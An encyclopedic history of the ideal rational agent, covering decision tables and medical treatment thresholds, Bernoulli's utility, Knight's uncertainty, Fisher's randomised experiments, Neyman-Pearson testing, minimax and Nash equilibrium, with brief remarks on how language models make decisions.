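# The ideal rational agent in the history of optimisation, game theory, randomised trials and machine learning

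## What it means to decide rationally: acts, states, probabilities and losses

In economics, statistics and artificial intelligence, a rational agent is an idealised decision-maker that always picks the option that scores best on a stated measure, given its information. Parts of the idea go back to seventeenth-century writing on gambling. Between the 1920s and the 1950s, mathematicians, statisticians and military planners turned it into a working method. They listed the options, assigned probabilities and values to the possible outcomes, and computed which option did best on average or in the worst case. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht calls this outlook mathematical rationality and traces it through optimisation, game theory, randomised experiments and statistical prediction, according to Bultheel's (2026) review of *The Irrational Decision*. Did these fields form one tradition, or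 do they only look like one in hindsight? Is an agent that maximises a score a sound model for an AI system?

### One decision, written as a table

A patient may have a certain disease, and the doctor, who has no further test to order, must either give a drug now or withhold it. Decision theorists call these two options *acts*. The possibilities the doctor cannot choose between, here that the patient is ill or healthy, are the *states* of the world. Each pairing of an act with a state produces an *outcome*. To compare outcomes, the doctor assigns each one a *loss*, a number for how bad it is. Economists more often use a *utility*, a number for how good it is, and changing the sign converts one into the other.

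| Loss | Patient is ill | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 20 | 10 |
| Do not treat | 100 | 0 |

The units are arbitrary. The drug reduces the harm from the disease but does not remove it, so an ill patient who gets the drug still has a loss of 20. A healthy patient who gets it suffers the side effects without any benefit. Neither row has the smaller loss in both columns, so the choice depends on how likely illness is.

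Write p for the probability that the patient is ill. The *expected loss* of an act is the average of its losses, each weighted by the probability of its state:

- Treat: 20p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 10p
- Do not treat: 100p + 0(1 − p) = 100p

Treating has the smaller expected loss when 10 + 10p is less than 100p, or when p is greater than 1/9 (about 11 per cent). At a probability of 20 per cent, the expected loss is 12 for treating and 20 for withholding treatment. At 5 per cent, the losses are 10.5 and 5, so the doctor should withhold treatment.

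If one of nine patients with the same symptoms is ill, withholding the drug from that patient adds 80 to the total loss. Giving it to the eight healthy patients adds eight times 10, which is also 80. The two mistakes therefore balance when the chance of illness is one in nine. With these losses, a doctor who waited until illness was more likely than not would decide badly, even though that threshold is sensible for predicting who is ill.

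Doctors know this calculation as the threshold model, which Pauker and Kassirer first described in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule, which is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not. Here B is 80 and H is 10, so the threshold is 1/9. Thresholds vary widely in practice. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

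The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. Multiplying every loss in the table by ten leaves it at 1/9, but raising the loss for needless treatment from 10 to 40, with the other losses unchanged, raises it to 1/3. A patient with a 20 per cent chance of illness therefore gets the drug under the first table but not under the second, even though the evidence about the disease is the same.

### Pascal's wager and Bernoulli's merchant

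Weighting gains by their chances began with games of chance, and Blaise Pascal applied it to belief in God. In notes left unfinished at his death in 1662, he argued that people who cannot know whether God exists must still bet one way or the other. At even odds, he reasoned, it would be imprudent not to stake one life for the chance of three. But the prize is an infinitely happy life, and infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so betting on God beats any alternative of finite worth, whatever the exact odds.

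The philosopher Ian Hacking called Pascal's wager "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* quotes him but cautions that the table of acts and states is a modern reconstruction, and that Pascal did not separate probabilities in the world from degrees of belief. Many objections dispute the values in the table rather than the method of multiplying them by probabilities. Perhaps salvation cannot have infinite worth, or perhaps a forgiving God would reward both bets alike, in which case the table gives no reason to prefer one.

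In the early eighteenth century, mathematicians valued a gamble at its average payout in money. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli challenged that rule in his 1738 paper *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. He described a very poor man with a lottery ticket that was equally likely to pay nothing or 20,000 ducats. The average payout was 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price.

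Bernoulli's cousin Nicolas posed a stronger counterexample to the old rule that a gamble is worth its expected winnings. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, doubling each time. The chance of each prize halves as the prize doubles, so each possible toss adds half a ducat to Paul's expected winnings. Because the number of tosses has no upper limit, his expected winnings are infinite. Yet Nicolas observed that any reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for twenty ducats.

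Bernoulli's answer was to average utility instead of money. He supposed that a small gain dx adds utility dy in inverse proportion to current wealth x, so that dy = b dx/x for some constant b. Integrating gives y = b log(x/a), where a is the starting wealth. Doubling a person's wealth therefore adds the same utility whether they are poor or rich. The coin game is then worth about four ducats to someone who owns a hundred and about six to someone who owns a thousand.

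His most relevant example is a merchant in Petersburg who has goods worth 10,000 rubles coming by sea from Amsterdam. Five ships in a hundred sink on that route, and insurance costs 800 rubles. If only the expected number of rubles matters, the merchant should refuse, since the average loss is only 500. On the logarithmic curve, he should insure if the rest of his fortune is below 5,043 rubles, and someone worth more than 14,243 can sensibly sell him the policy. As with the two tables for the drug, the advice changes even though the odds are the same, here because losing the cargo hurts a poor merchant more.

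Nothing in the argument requires a logarithm, though. By 1728 the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer had reached the same idea using a square root, which valued the coin game at just under three ducats. Bernoulli allowed exceptions to his own rule, such as a rich prisoner with 2,000 ducats who needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. Axioms that tie a utility scale to a person's own choices came only with game theory in the 1940s. Nicolas accepted the new rule for a man weighing his own prospects, but thought the case changed when a third person, placed like a judge, had to value them fairly. A doctor choosing for a patient is in roughly the same position as that third person.

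### Knight on risk and uncertainty

So far we have taken the probabilities as given. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished three kinds by where they come from. The chance of a six with a perfect die follows from the die itself, so there is no need to throw it repeatedly to find out. The chance that a building will burn can't be derived from any principle, so insurers count past fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory faces a nearly unique situation, without an adequate class of similar cases to count, and has to rely on an estimate and some feeling for how good it is.

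Knight called the measurable kinds "risk" and the last "uncertainty" for an economic reason. A champagne maker loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting, so the loss is a fixed cost, like wages, and the customer pays for it. Insurance does the same for fires by pooling many owners. Producers can therefore include a measurable risk in the price of the product, and bearing it earns them no profit. Knight argued that profit comes from the uncertainty that nobody can pool in this way.

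Rakow (2010), in *Risk, uncertainty and prophet*, traces the distinction through economics and psychology to modern experiments on choices with unknown odds. It is less absolute than its reputation suggests. Knight wrote that the kinds shade into one another, and he conceded that a person facing a single case, taken in isolation, will act on an estimate just as on a known chance. The doctor can do this too, using the same threshold of 1/9 whether p is a frequency from the records of a thousand similar patients or an opinion about a disease that appeared last month. With only an opinion, however, the doctor has no assurance that the losses will average out as computed over many patients, and the calculation will not reveal whether the opinion is badly wrong.

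### Three questions inside the word "rational"

Bernoulli wrote that anyone who bets part of his fortune on a mathematically fair game "acts irrationally". A few pages later he wrote that his propositions agree perfectly with experience. The first remark is about how people ought to choose and the second is about how they do choose, so the two are in tension if people commonly take fair bets. The word "rational" is now also used for what a machine should be built to do, and evidence on one of these three questions is easily mistaken for evidence on another.

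Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave written cases to 41 participants, 39 of them practising physicians. The instructions stated the probability above which treatment was justified, calculated from published benefits and harms. Participants treated less often as the balance of benefit and harm worsened. But in one version of a case with a 50 per cent chance of a clot in the lungs, 25 of the 41 withheld treatment even though the calculation still favoured it. A model that combined the calculation with each physician's anticipated regret fitted the answers better. Djulbegovic and colleagues conclude that the physicians were not simply miscalculating. That is plausible, but the threshold was stated only before the first version of each case, so miscalculation may explain some of the departures in later versions.

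It is harder to say whether those 25 chose badly. Suppose a doctor in the first example withholds the drug from a patient whose chance of illness, according to the records, is 20 per cent. The doctor may believe that the chance is under 1/9, or may accept the 20 per cent but assign a loss of 40 to harming a healthy patient, which raises the threshold to 1/3. An observer who sees only the choice cannot tell which explanation is right. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) addresses this problem in language models, the AI systems that generate text, by asking a model for its probability of disease separately from its decision, then inferring what losses would explain the decision.

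The usual view is that people should minimise expected loss and that departures are mistakes, but some specialists doubt this. In the notebook *Decision Theory*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubts that the theories capture rationality well, because they fit human conduct poorly. Shalizi opens with a story from the mathematician Persi Diaconis, who was agonising over whether to move from Stanford to Harvard. A friend suggested that Diaconis, as a leading decision theorist, might try calculating the expected utility. "Come on, Sandy," Diaconis blurted out, "this is serious." The story proves nothing about the theory, but it suggests that someone who knows the method well can find the inputs hardest to supply when the stakes are highest.

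The question about machines is separate from the other two. A hospital could buy software that imitates its doctors, applies the 1/9 rule, or reports p and leaves the decision to the doctor and patient. Even someone convinced that a doctor should minimise expected loss might prefer the last, because a program that applies the rule uses the same losses for every patient. Current AI systems do not settle the question either. Developers do not explicitly design language models to maximise expected payoff, and the models need not behave like people, as *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) points out. Its tests found that models trained to reason at length and models tuned for conversation form two distinct groups in how they handle risky choices. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' choices about accepting paid work were roughly rational given their own stated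 chances of success, but a model's choices can be consistent with its estimate of its own ability even when that estimate is poor.

### What the calculation needs from outside

The arithmetic in the doctor's case took two lines, and everything else came from somewhere else:

- the options (treat or do not treat, when a real doctor might wait a day);
- the states (ill or healthy, with no mild cases);
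- the probability of each state;
- the loss for each outcome.

A central question in the history of the rational agent is who supplies the acts, states, probabilities and losses. A gambler supplies all four for himself, while a general, a drug regulator or a programmer supplies them for other people. The probabilities can also come from a file of past cases, without anyone forming an opinion. The losses are usually the hardest to settle. Even for a single disease, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how best to find the treatment threshold, which shifts with the weight that individual clinicians and patients give to harms and benefits.

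A program that receives an incomplete table may fill the gap with a guess. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes an attempt to train small language models to notice when a cost is missing and name it. The models learned to do this but became worse at deciding complete problems. The researchers eventually used two models, one to check whether the problem is complete and another to solve it.

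## Randomised field experiments and tests as rules of action, 1919–1939

The doctor in the first example had to take the probability of illness from past records or personal opinion. Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, found another source of probabilities for experiments. If a shuffled pack of cards decides which plot of land gets which fertiliser, the experimenter knows the odds of every possible layout. From those odds, the experimenter can calculate how often a useless fertiliser would look good by luck, but not the chance that the fertiliser works.

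### Why Fisher shuffled the plots

In 1919 Sir John Russell, director of the Rothamsted agricultural station in England, invited Fisher to find out whether the station's old records held more information than its staff had extracted. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, describes how this work led Fisher to a theory of experiments within about seven years.

The main difficulty was uneven soil. In 1910 two researchers at Rothamsted, Mercer and Hall, treated an acre of wheat uniformly and harvested it as 500 small plots. Fisher reported in *Principles of Plot Experimentation in Relation to the Statistical Interpretation* (1932) that, even after smoothing, yields ranged from about 27 bushels an acre in the poor patches to about 37 in the good ones. Differences that large could hide the effect of a fertiliser that raised yields by 10 per cent, or make a useless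 one look effective because it had been applied to good ground.

Suppose a manured acre yields 10 per cent more than a similar acre without manure. To judge the result, a farmer needs to know how often two acres treated alike would differ by that much. In *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), Fisher estimated that it would take about 500 years of records to find directly the difference that chance alone would exceed only one year in twenty. Ten years would be enough if one assumed that the differences follow the standard theory of errors. His boldest step, as Speed puts it, was to argue that the farmer needs no earlier records. If an experimenter repeats each treatment on several plots and assigns the plots at random, the differences between plots with the same treatment show how much yields vary for other reasons.

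*Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925) had already explained how to assign treatments to plots at random. To compare five treatments on 20 strips of land, Fisher shuffled 20 cards, four for each treatment, and laid them out in order. He then improved the layout by dividing the strips into blocks of five neighbours and shuffling within each block, so that every treatment appeared once in each block. He tried this on strips of mangolds, a root crop, which had all received the same treatment, so he could check the estimated error against the true one. The estimate was 88.7 and the true figure was 92.0.

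Fisher admitted that a fixed order, A B C D E and then back, would have produced smaller errors in that field, because its fertility changed steadily from one end to the other. But the experimenter would not have known how small the errors were. A regular pattern of treatments may line up with a regular pattern in the soil, and the differences between plots treated alike then cannot be used to estimate the error in comparing plots treated differently.

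Speed notes that in 1926 Fisher could not have pointed to any experiment successfully designed and analysed on these principles. But they spread quickly, to sugar in Australia, rubber in Malaya and potatoes in Canada, and medical researchers took up randomised trials in the 1940s. Even a sound experiment may be a poor guide for a farmer planning next year's crop, because yields often vary far more from year to year than between plots in the same year.

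### Eight cups of tea

Fisher's best-known example is a tea-tasting experiment. A colleague, Muriel Bristol, said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. According to the magazine *Distillations*, another man present suggested testing her, and Fisher worked out the design on the spot. His chapter on the experiment in *The Design of Experiments* (1935) was reprinted as *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956). The experimenter prepares eight cups, four with the milk first and four with the tea first, and presents them in random order. The lady knows there are four of each and must pick out the four with the milk first.

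She can choose four cups from eight in (8 × 7 × 6 × 5)/(4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70 ways, and only one of them is correct. Someone who is guessing therefore has a 1 in 70 chance of a perfect score, or about 1.4 per cent.

| Milk-first cups correctly picked | Selections out of 70 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 2 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 |

Three right out of four is weak evidence of skill, because a guesser does at least that well in 17 cases out of 70, or 24 per cent of the time. With six cups instead of eight, there would be only 20 possible selections, and a guesser would get even a perfect score one time in twenty.

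The random order justifies the figure of 1/70. Suppose the lady can taste no difference and always picks the first four cups. If the host has shuffled the cups properly, she has a 1 in 70 chance of being right, as she would with any other way of guessing. If the host pours all the milk-first cups first for convenience, she is right every time. Shuffling means the experimenter doesn't need to know anything about her habits, just as randomisation meant Fisher didn't need to map the soil.

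### Student's case for balance

William Sealy Gosset, who worked for the Guinness brewery and published as "Student", wanted randomisation in a trial on schoolchildren but thought that its drawbacks in field experiments often outweighed its benefits.

The trial took place in Lanarkshire, Scotland, in the spring of 1930. For four months, 10,000 children in 67 schools were to get three-quarters of a pint of milk a day, half of them raw milk and half pasteurised, while another 10,000 got none. Teachers divided the children by ballot or by alphabetical order. If this gave one group too many well-fed or ill-nourished children, they swapped some to balance the groups. In *The Lanarkshire Milk Experiment*, Student (1931) called this "a fatal mistake". At the start, the children who got no milk were already ahead by about three months' growth in weight and four months' in height. Student suspected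 that teachers had unconsciously given the milk to the children who seemed to need it.

This damaged the results in more than one way. Poorly nourished children might benefit more from milk than the others. The schools also weighed everyone in indoor clothes, in February and again in June, and Student reasoned that better-off children had more winter clothing to shed, which would hide some of their weight gain. The figures fit his explanation, since the milk drinkers' advantage was 8 to 10 per cent of the gain in height but 30 to 45 per cent of the gain in weight. Gerald Leighton, who helped to write the official report, had seen something similar in an earlier trial. *Milk Consumption and the Growth of School Children* (Leighton and Clark, 1929) mentioned one group in that trial where the best-nourished children had become the controls.

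Even Fisher overlooked a flaw in the Lanarkshire milk experiment. He and the agricultural scientist Stephen Bartlett found evidence in its figures that raw milk was better than pasteurised. Student pointed out that no school had supplied both kinds, so the difference might have come from the schools. Senn (2022), in *Student and the Lanarkshire milk experiment*, adds that the official report did not make clear how many schools had received each kind.

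Student proposed matching children in pairs by age, sex, size and condition, then tossing a coin to decide which of each pair got the milk. To compare raw with pasteurised milk he preferred twins, and claimed that 50 identical pairs would give more reliable results than the 20,000 children had, but he gave no calculation. *The Power of Twins* calculates that detecting the effect of milk on height would take about 143 pairs, against 5,564 unrelated children in each group. That is nearly three times Student's figure, but still about 97 per cent fewer children than the unrelated groups would need.

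In field trials, Student wanted matched plots without random assignment. To compare two varieties of barley, A and B, he favoured sowing strips in the order A B B A. Suppose fertility rises steadily across the four strips, adding 1, 2, 3 and 4 units to their yields. Variety A gains 1 + 4 = 5 and B gains 2 + 3 = 5, so the effect of the slope cancels out. Random assignment might produce A A B B, which would give B a four-unit advantage from the soil alone. Perhaps Student saw less danger in a fixed pattern on soil than in a teacher's judgement because the pattern leaves nobody free to favour particular plots.

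Barbacki and Fisher (1936) replied with data in *A Test of the Supposed Precision of Systematic Arrangements*. They took yields from 1,500 short rows of a single variety of wheat, grouped them into strips and labelled the strips A B B A across the field. Any difference between A and B was therefore error. A came out ahead by 1.7 per cent, whereas the typical error would have been 0.7 per cent if chance had decided the order within each group of four. An experimenter using the fixed pattern would have estimated the error at only 0.66 per cent, and would probably have wrongly concluded that A was the better variety.

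That example compares the error of one layout with the typical error of many, in a single field, so it shows that balance can fail badly but not how often. Fisher's other argument does not depend on the field. If a balanced layout does remove soil differences from the comparison of A and B, those differences remain in the variation between strips, which the experimenter uses to estimate the error. The estimate is then too large, and the experimenter misses real improvements. Student maintained until his death in 1937 that the extra precision was worth more than a strictly valid estimate, and Speed sees "little doubt" that he was right. Student's view is reasonable for someone who only wants to choose the better barley, but convincing a sceptic requires knowing the size of the error.

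### Two kinds of error

A lady who is guessing has a 1/70 chance of identifying every cup correctly. This figure does not show how often a lady with a real but imperfect palate would fail the test. Nor does it explain why a perfect score should count in her favour, since a guesser is just as likely to get every cup wrong. A perfect score counts because someone with the ability she claims would achieve it, so the inference already involves a second hypothesis.

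Egon Pearson, a London statistician, wanted that second hypothesis stated. Before then, according to Lehmann's *Introduction to Neyman and Pearson (1933)* (1992), investigators had used intuition to choose what to measure in a test. Pearson and the Polish mathematician Jerzy Neyman looked for a way to prove that one test was better than another. Fisher refereed the resulting paper for the Royal Society and, in *Referee's report by Ronald Aylmer Fisher* (1932), recommended it as "a considerable advance".

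A Neyman–Pearson test chooses between a hypothesis H and an alternative J. Rejecting H when it is true is a Type I error, with probability α. Accepting H when J is true is a Type II error, with probability β. The *power* of the test is 1 − β, the chance of rejecting H when J is true. The user first fixes the largest acceptable α, then looks for the rule with the smallest β.

Suppose the doctor now has a test strip that turns one of five colours. H is the hypothesis that the patient is healthy, J is the hypothesis that the patient is ill, and rejecting H means giving the drug. The numbers are invented.

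| Colour | Per 100 healthy patients | Per 100 ill patients | Ratio, ill to healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Orange | 4 | 32 | 8 |
| Yellow | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Green | 20 | 13 | 0.65 |
| Blue | 70 | 10 | 0.14 |

The doctor will treat at most 5 per cent of healthy patients. Treating on yellow alone reaches this limit and catches 25 per cent of the ill. Treating on red and orange also reaches it but catches 52 per cent, the most that any set of colours within the limit can catch. With a limit of 10 per cent, the doctor can add yellow and catch 77 per cent.

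In symbols, the problem is to choose a set R of results that makes the total of P(x | J) over R as large as possible, while keeping the total of P(x | H) over R at or below α. This is an optimisation problem, with the power as its objective function and the limit α as its constraint. Neyman and Pearson's solution is to rank the results by their likelihood ratio, P(x | J)/P(x | H), and to reject H whenever the ratio exceeds a cut-off k, set so that the total of P(x | H) over R equals α. The ratio measures how much including a result in R raises the chance of treating an ill patient, relative to how much it raises the chance of treating a healthy one. Any other rule with the same α replaces some results above the cut-off with results below it, so it catches fewer of the ill.

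The calculation uses neither the probability of illness nor the losses from the first example, but the choice of α depends on both. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. On average, the strips will turn yellow for 12.5 ill patients and 47.5 healthy ones. Treating the ill patients prevents 12.5 × 80 = 1,000 units of loss, and treating the healthy ones adds 47.5 × 10 = 475. The doctor should therefore treat on yellow, but the 5 per cent limit does not allow it. A conventional limit that suits one disease may cause avoidable losses when applied to another.

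### Weighing evidence or choosing an action

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *The Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, doubted that any test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis was true or false. They proposed looking instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run. Neyman later called this *inductive behaviour*. In his 1950 textbook, which Lehmann quotes in *Neyman's Statistical Philosophy* (1995), accepting a hypothesis means "only to decide to take action A rather than action B", and does not require believing the hypothesis.

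Fisher wanted a test to provide more than a rule of action. At a heated meeting of the Royal Statistical Society in December 1934, he presented likelihood as a measure of rational belief when reasoning from a sample to a population. Neyman replied by asking whether one could build a theory of statistics without likelihood. Fisher was still pursuing the disagreement in 1955.

Neyman did not always keep to his own position. Lehmann cites a 1961 paper on galaxies in which Neyman reported "strong evidence" that some clusters were unstable, which is a claim about galaxies rather than a choice between actions. In *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?*, Mayo (1992) argues that Pearson never fully shared the behavioural view and regarded a test as a means of learning. But much of her evidence comes from what Pearson wrote in 1955 and later, and he had co-authored the sentence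 about behaviour in 1933.

Factory inspection suits Neyman's view well. A manufacturer who accepts or rejects thousands of batches of bolts cares how many mistakes the rule makes, and has little reason to form an opinion about each batch. A single patient is a harder case. Under the 5 per cent rule, the doctor gives the drug whether the strip turns red or orange, and the stated error rates are the same, although red is 20 times as common among the ill as among the healthy and orange only 8 times. For Fisher, the red strip is stronger evidence of illness, and the doctor should take that into account. Neyman's rule specifies only the action, so it treats the two colours alike.

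## Game theory and the measurement of utility, 1928–1947

Fisher could treat the soil as fixed, because a plot does not become less fertile when an experimenter chooses it for a new fertiliser. A chess player, by contrast, faces an opponent who wants to win and picks each move with the player's likely plans in mind, so neither shuffling cards nor consulting records of past games gives reliable odds for the opponent's next move.

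Chess masters in the early twentieth century disagreed about whether to study the opponent. Leonard (2009), in *New Light on von Neumann*, describes how Wilhelm Steinitz and Siegbert Tarrasch looked for the best move in each position, whoever the opponent was. Emanuel Lasker, the world champion, instead played unorthodox lines to unsettle his opponents. In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo analysed chess without any psychology. The Hungarian mathematician John von Neumann took the same approach to games in general, in a paper he presented at Göttingen in December 1926 and published in 1928.

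### The minimax theorem

Suppose two players, Row and Column, each choose one of two options in secret and then reveal their choices. The table gives the amount Column pays Row, and a negative number means Row pays Column. One player's gain is always the other's loss, which makes the game *zero-sum*.

| Payment to Row | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 2 | −1 |
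| Row plays bottom | −1 | 1 |

If Row has to settle on one option, Row could lose 1 with either, so the best result Row can guarantee is −1. Column can limit its loss to 1 by playing right. That leaves a gap between −1 and 1, and the players can't close it by trying to outguess each other. Row plays top if Column will play left. A Column who foresees this plays right, a Row who foresees that plays bottom, and a Column who foresees that goes back to left.

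The way out is to let chance choose. A *mixed strategy* is a list of probabilities, one for each option. Suppose Row plays top with probability p:

- If Column plays left, Row averages 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1.
- If Column plays right, Row averages −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p.

The first average rises with p and the second falls, so Row's worst-case average is highest where the two are equal. That happens at p = 0.4, where both averages are 0.2. Row could mark four out of ten cards "top", then shuffle all ten and draw one each round. Row then gets 0.2 a round on average whatever Column does, even if Column knows about the four cards. The same calculation for Column gives a probability of 0.4 for left, which holds Row to an average of 0.2 whatever Row does, so there is no longer a gap between what Row can guarantee and what Column can hold Row to.

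Von Neumann proved that mixed strategies close the gap between Row's best guarantee and Column's lowest ceiling in every two-person zero-sum game with a finite number of options. When Row uses the mixed strategy p and Column uses q, Row's average payoff is E(p, q). Each p guarantees Row at least the smallest E(p, q) over all q, and M is the largest of these guarantees. Each q limits Row to at most the largest E(p, q) over all p, and N is the smallest of these ceilings. Row's guarantee can never exceed Column's ceiling, so M is at most N. The *minimax theorem* is the much harder result that M = N. This common number is the *value* of the game, which is 0.2 in this example.

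The French mathematician Émile Borel had already used mixed strategies in an extended version of paper, stone, scissors. But as Nakayama points out in *The Dawn of Modern Theory of Games* (2006), Borel did not anticipate the minimax equality. Von Neumann gave this as his reason for rejecting Maurice Fréchet's later proposal that Borel was the founder of game theory. In *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (2001), Kjeldsen argues that in 1928 von Neumann was himself unaware of the theorem's connection with linear inequalities, which later reappeared as duality in linear programming.

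Shuffling the cards protects Row in much the same way as shuffling the cups protected Fisher's tea experiment, because neither requires knowing the other person's habits. But if Column plays left every time, Row's mixed strategy still averages only 0.2, while always playing top would earn 2. If Row switches to top, Row gives up the guarantee, and Column may have played left on purpose to prompt the switch. Poker players face the same choice when they decide how often to bluff, and so did the designers of the first poker programs to beat professionals.

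### Utility from choices between gambles

An average of 0.2 means little unless the payoffs are numbers that one can sensibly average. Bernoulli's merchant showed why amounts of money are not always the right numbers to use. But by the 1930s many economists no longer believed that utility has a size. They thought that a person's choices reveal only an order, such as tea before coffee and coffee before water. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that this was a serious problem for expected utility, because nobody can be required to maximise the average of a numerical quantity that doesn't exist.

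The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had found an answer in 1926. People's choices between uncertain prospects show how much risk they will accept to get something better, so they reveal more than the order of their preferences. Von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with the Viennese economist Oskar Morgenstern in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. They discussed it mostly in words in the first edition and added the full derivation to the second in 1947.

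Their theory is about preferences between *lotteries*, which give each possible outcome a stated probability. Textbooks now usually reduce the assumptions, or axioms, to three:

- *Ordering*: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent, and the preferences never run in a circle.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
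- *Independence*: if lottery L is at least as good as lottery M, then a chance p of L with a chance 1 − p of some third lottery N is at least as good as a chance p of M with the same chance of N.

A person's preferences can be turned into numbers by giving the best outcome, A, a utility of 1 and the worst, C, a utility of 0. The person then compares getting another outcome, B, for certain with gambles between A and C. If they are indifferent between B and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.6.

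The person is then offered a coin toss that pays B on heads and C on tails. By independence, the 60/40 gamble can replace B without making the offer better or worse. This gives the person a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of getting A, and otherwise C. This step assumes that only the overall chances matter, not the number of stages in the gamble. Someone who satisfies the axioms must therefore prefer the coin toss to a 0.25 chance of A with C otherwise, even though the coin toss can never pay A.

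The same replacement works for any lottery. If the outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, replacing each outcome in this way leaves a single gamble between A and C. The chance of A in that gamble is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, which is the lottery's expected utility. Since the person prefers A to C, they prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points is arbitrary, like the numbers given to the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer. Any other two numbers give the same ranking of lotteries, as long as A gets the higher one.

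The doctor could use this method to fill in the table of losses, which put needless treatment at 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. A patient who agreed with the figure would be indifferent between having the side effects for sure and taking a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of untreated illness and a 90 per cent chance of health without the drug.

### What the theorem leaves open

HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* describes the 1944 hypothesis as formally identical to Bernoulli's but different in interpretation. Bernoulli started from the utility curve, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern started from choices and used the curve to summarise them. Under their interpretation, telling Bernoulli's merchant to insure because it gives him higher utility would be circular, since the evidence for that utility is his willingness to insure.

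The theorem also doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer A to C. A person who prefers illness to health can satisfy all three axioms, and illness will then have the higher utility. Two people's utilities can't be compared because each scale has its own arbitrary end points, so a doctor with one dose and two patients can't decide who gets it by comparing their utilities.

The theory also takes probabilities as given. According to the encyclopedia article *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*, it covers choices in which the chances are objectively known. It fits Peter's coin game, but Knight's manufacturer, deciding whether to enlarge the factory, has no such chances to put into the formula.

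Experimenters soon tested whether people obey the axioms. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people gambles for real money, built a utility curve for each person from the bets they accepted, and used it to predict their choices in more complicated gambles. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, quotes their conclusion that the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped", though right in general direction. The independence axiom proved the most open to attack, and the French economist Maurice Allais soon identified choices many people make that violate it.

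### Nash equilibrium and the problem of choosing one

Planning for the worst makes sense in a zero-sum game because the opponent is trying to cause it. When both sides can gain from the same outcome, as allies or a seller and a customer usually can, Row has no particular reason to expect Column to choose whatever hurts Row most.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern dealt with larger games by asking which groups of players would join forces and how they would divide the proceeds. They called a set of divisions stable if it met certain consistency conditions, and interpreted such a set as a social convention. Nakayama notes, for example, that with one seller and two buyers, the buyers may collude to lower the price under a stable convention.

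John Nash, a graduate student at Princeton, analysed games without coalitions. In a one-page paper of 1950, he defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the others. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, suggest testing for an equilibrium by asking whether any player would want to change strategy if all the players announced their strategies at once. In the first game of this section, the only equilibrium is for Row to play top and Column to play left, each with probability 0.4. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies.

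Holt and Roth give a good reason for taking equilibrium seriously as advice. If an adviser tells all the players what to do and the advice is not an equilibrium, at least one of them would do better by ignoring it if the others followed it. When a game has many equilibria, this test doesn't determine which one to recommend.

The economist Thomas Schelling tested a game with many equilibria in the 1950s. Two people who cannot communicate each write down a claim on $100. If the claims add up to no more than $100, both get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. Claims of $50 each are an equilibrium, but so are $70 and $30, or $99 and $1, because either person would get nothing by claiming more and would receive less by claiming less. Of Schelling's 40 respondents, 36 claimed $50.

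Another of Schelling's questions, which Roth also reports, makes it less likely that they were trying to be fair. Three people labelled A, B and C each write the letters in some order. If all three orders match, the person whose letter comes first gets $3, the second gets $2 and the third gets $1. Nine of 12 As, 10 of 12 Bs and 14 of 16 Cs wrote ABC, although this order gave C the smallest prize. The questions were hypothetical and Schelling called his sample unscientific, but the answers clearly converged on alphabetical order, even though the payoffs did not depend on the alphabet.

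When a two-person zero-sum game has several equilibria, the players don't need to coordinate on one, because all the equilibria have the same value and any equilibrium strategy for one player works equally well against any of the other's. In Schelling's game, by contrast, if one player expects a 70/30 split and claims $70 while the other claims $50, both get nothing.

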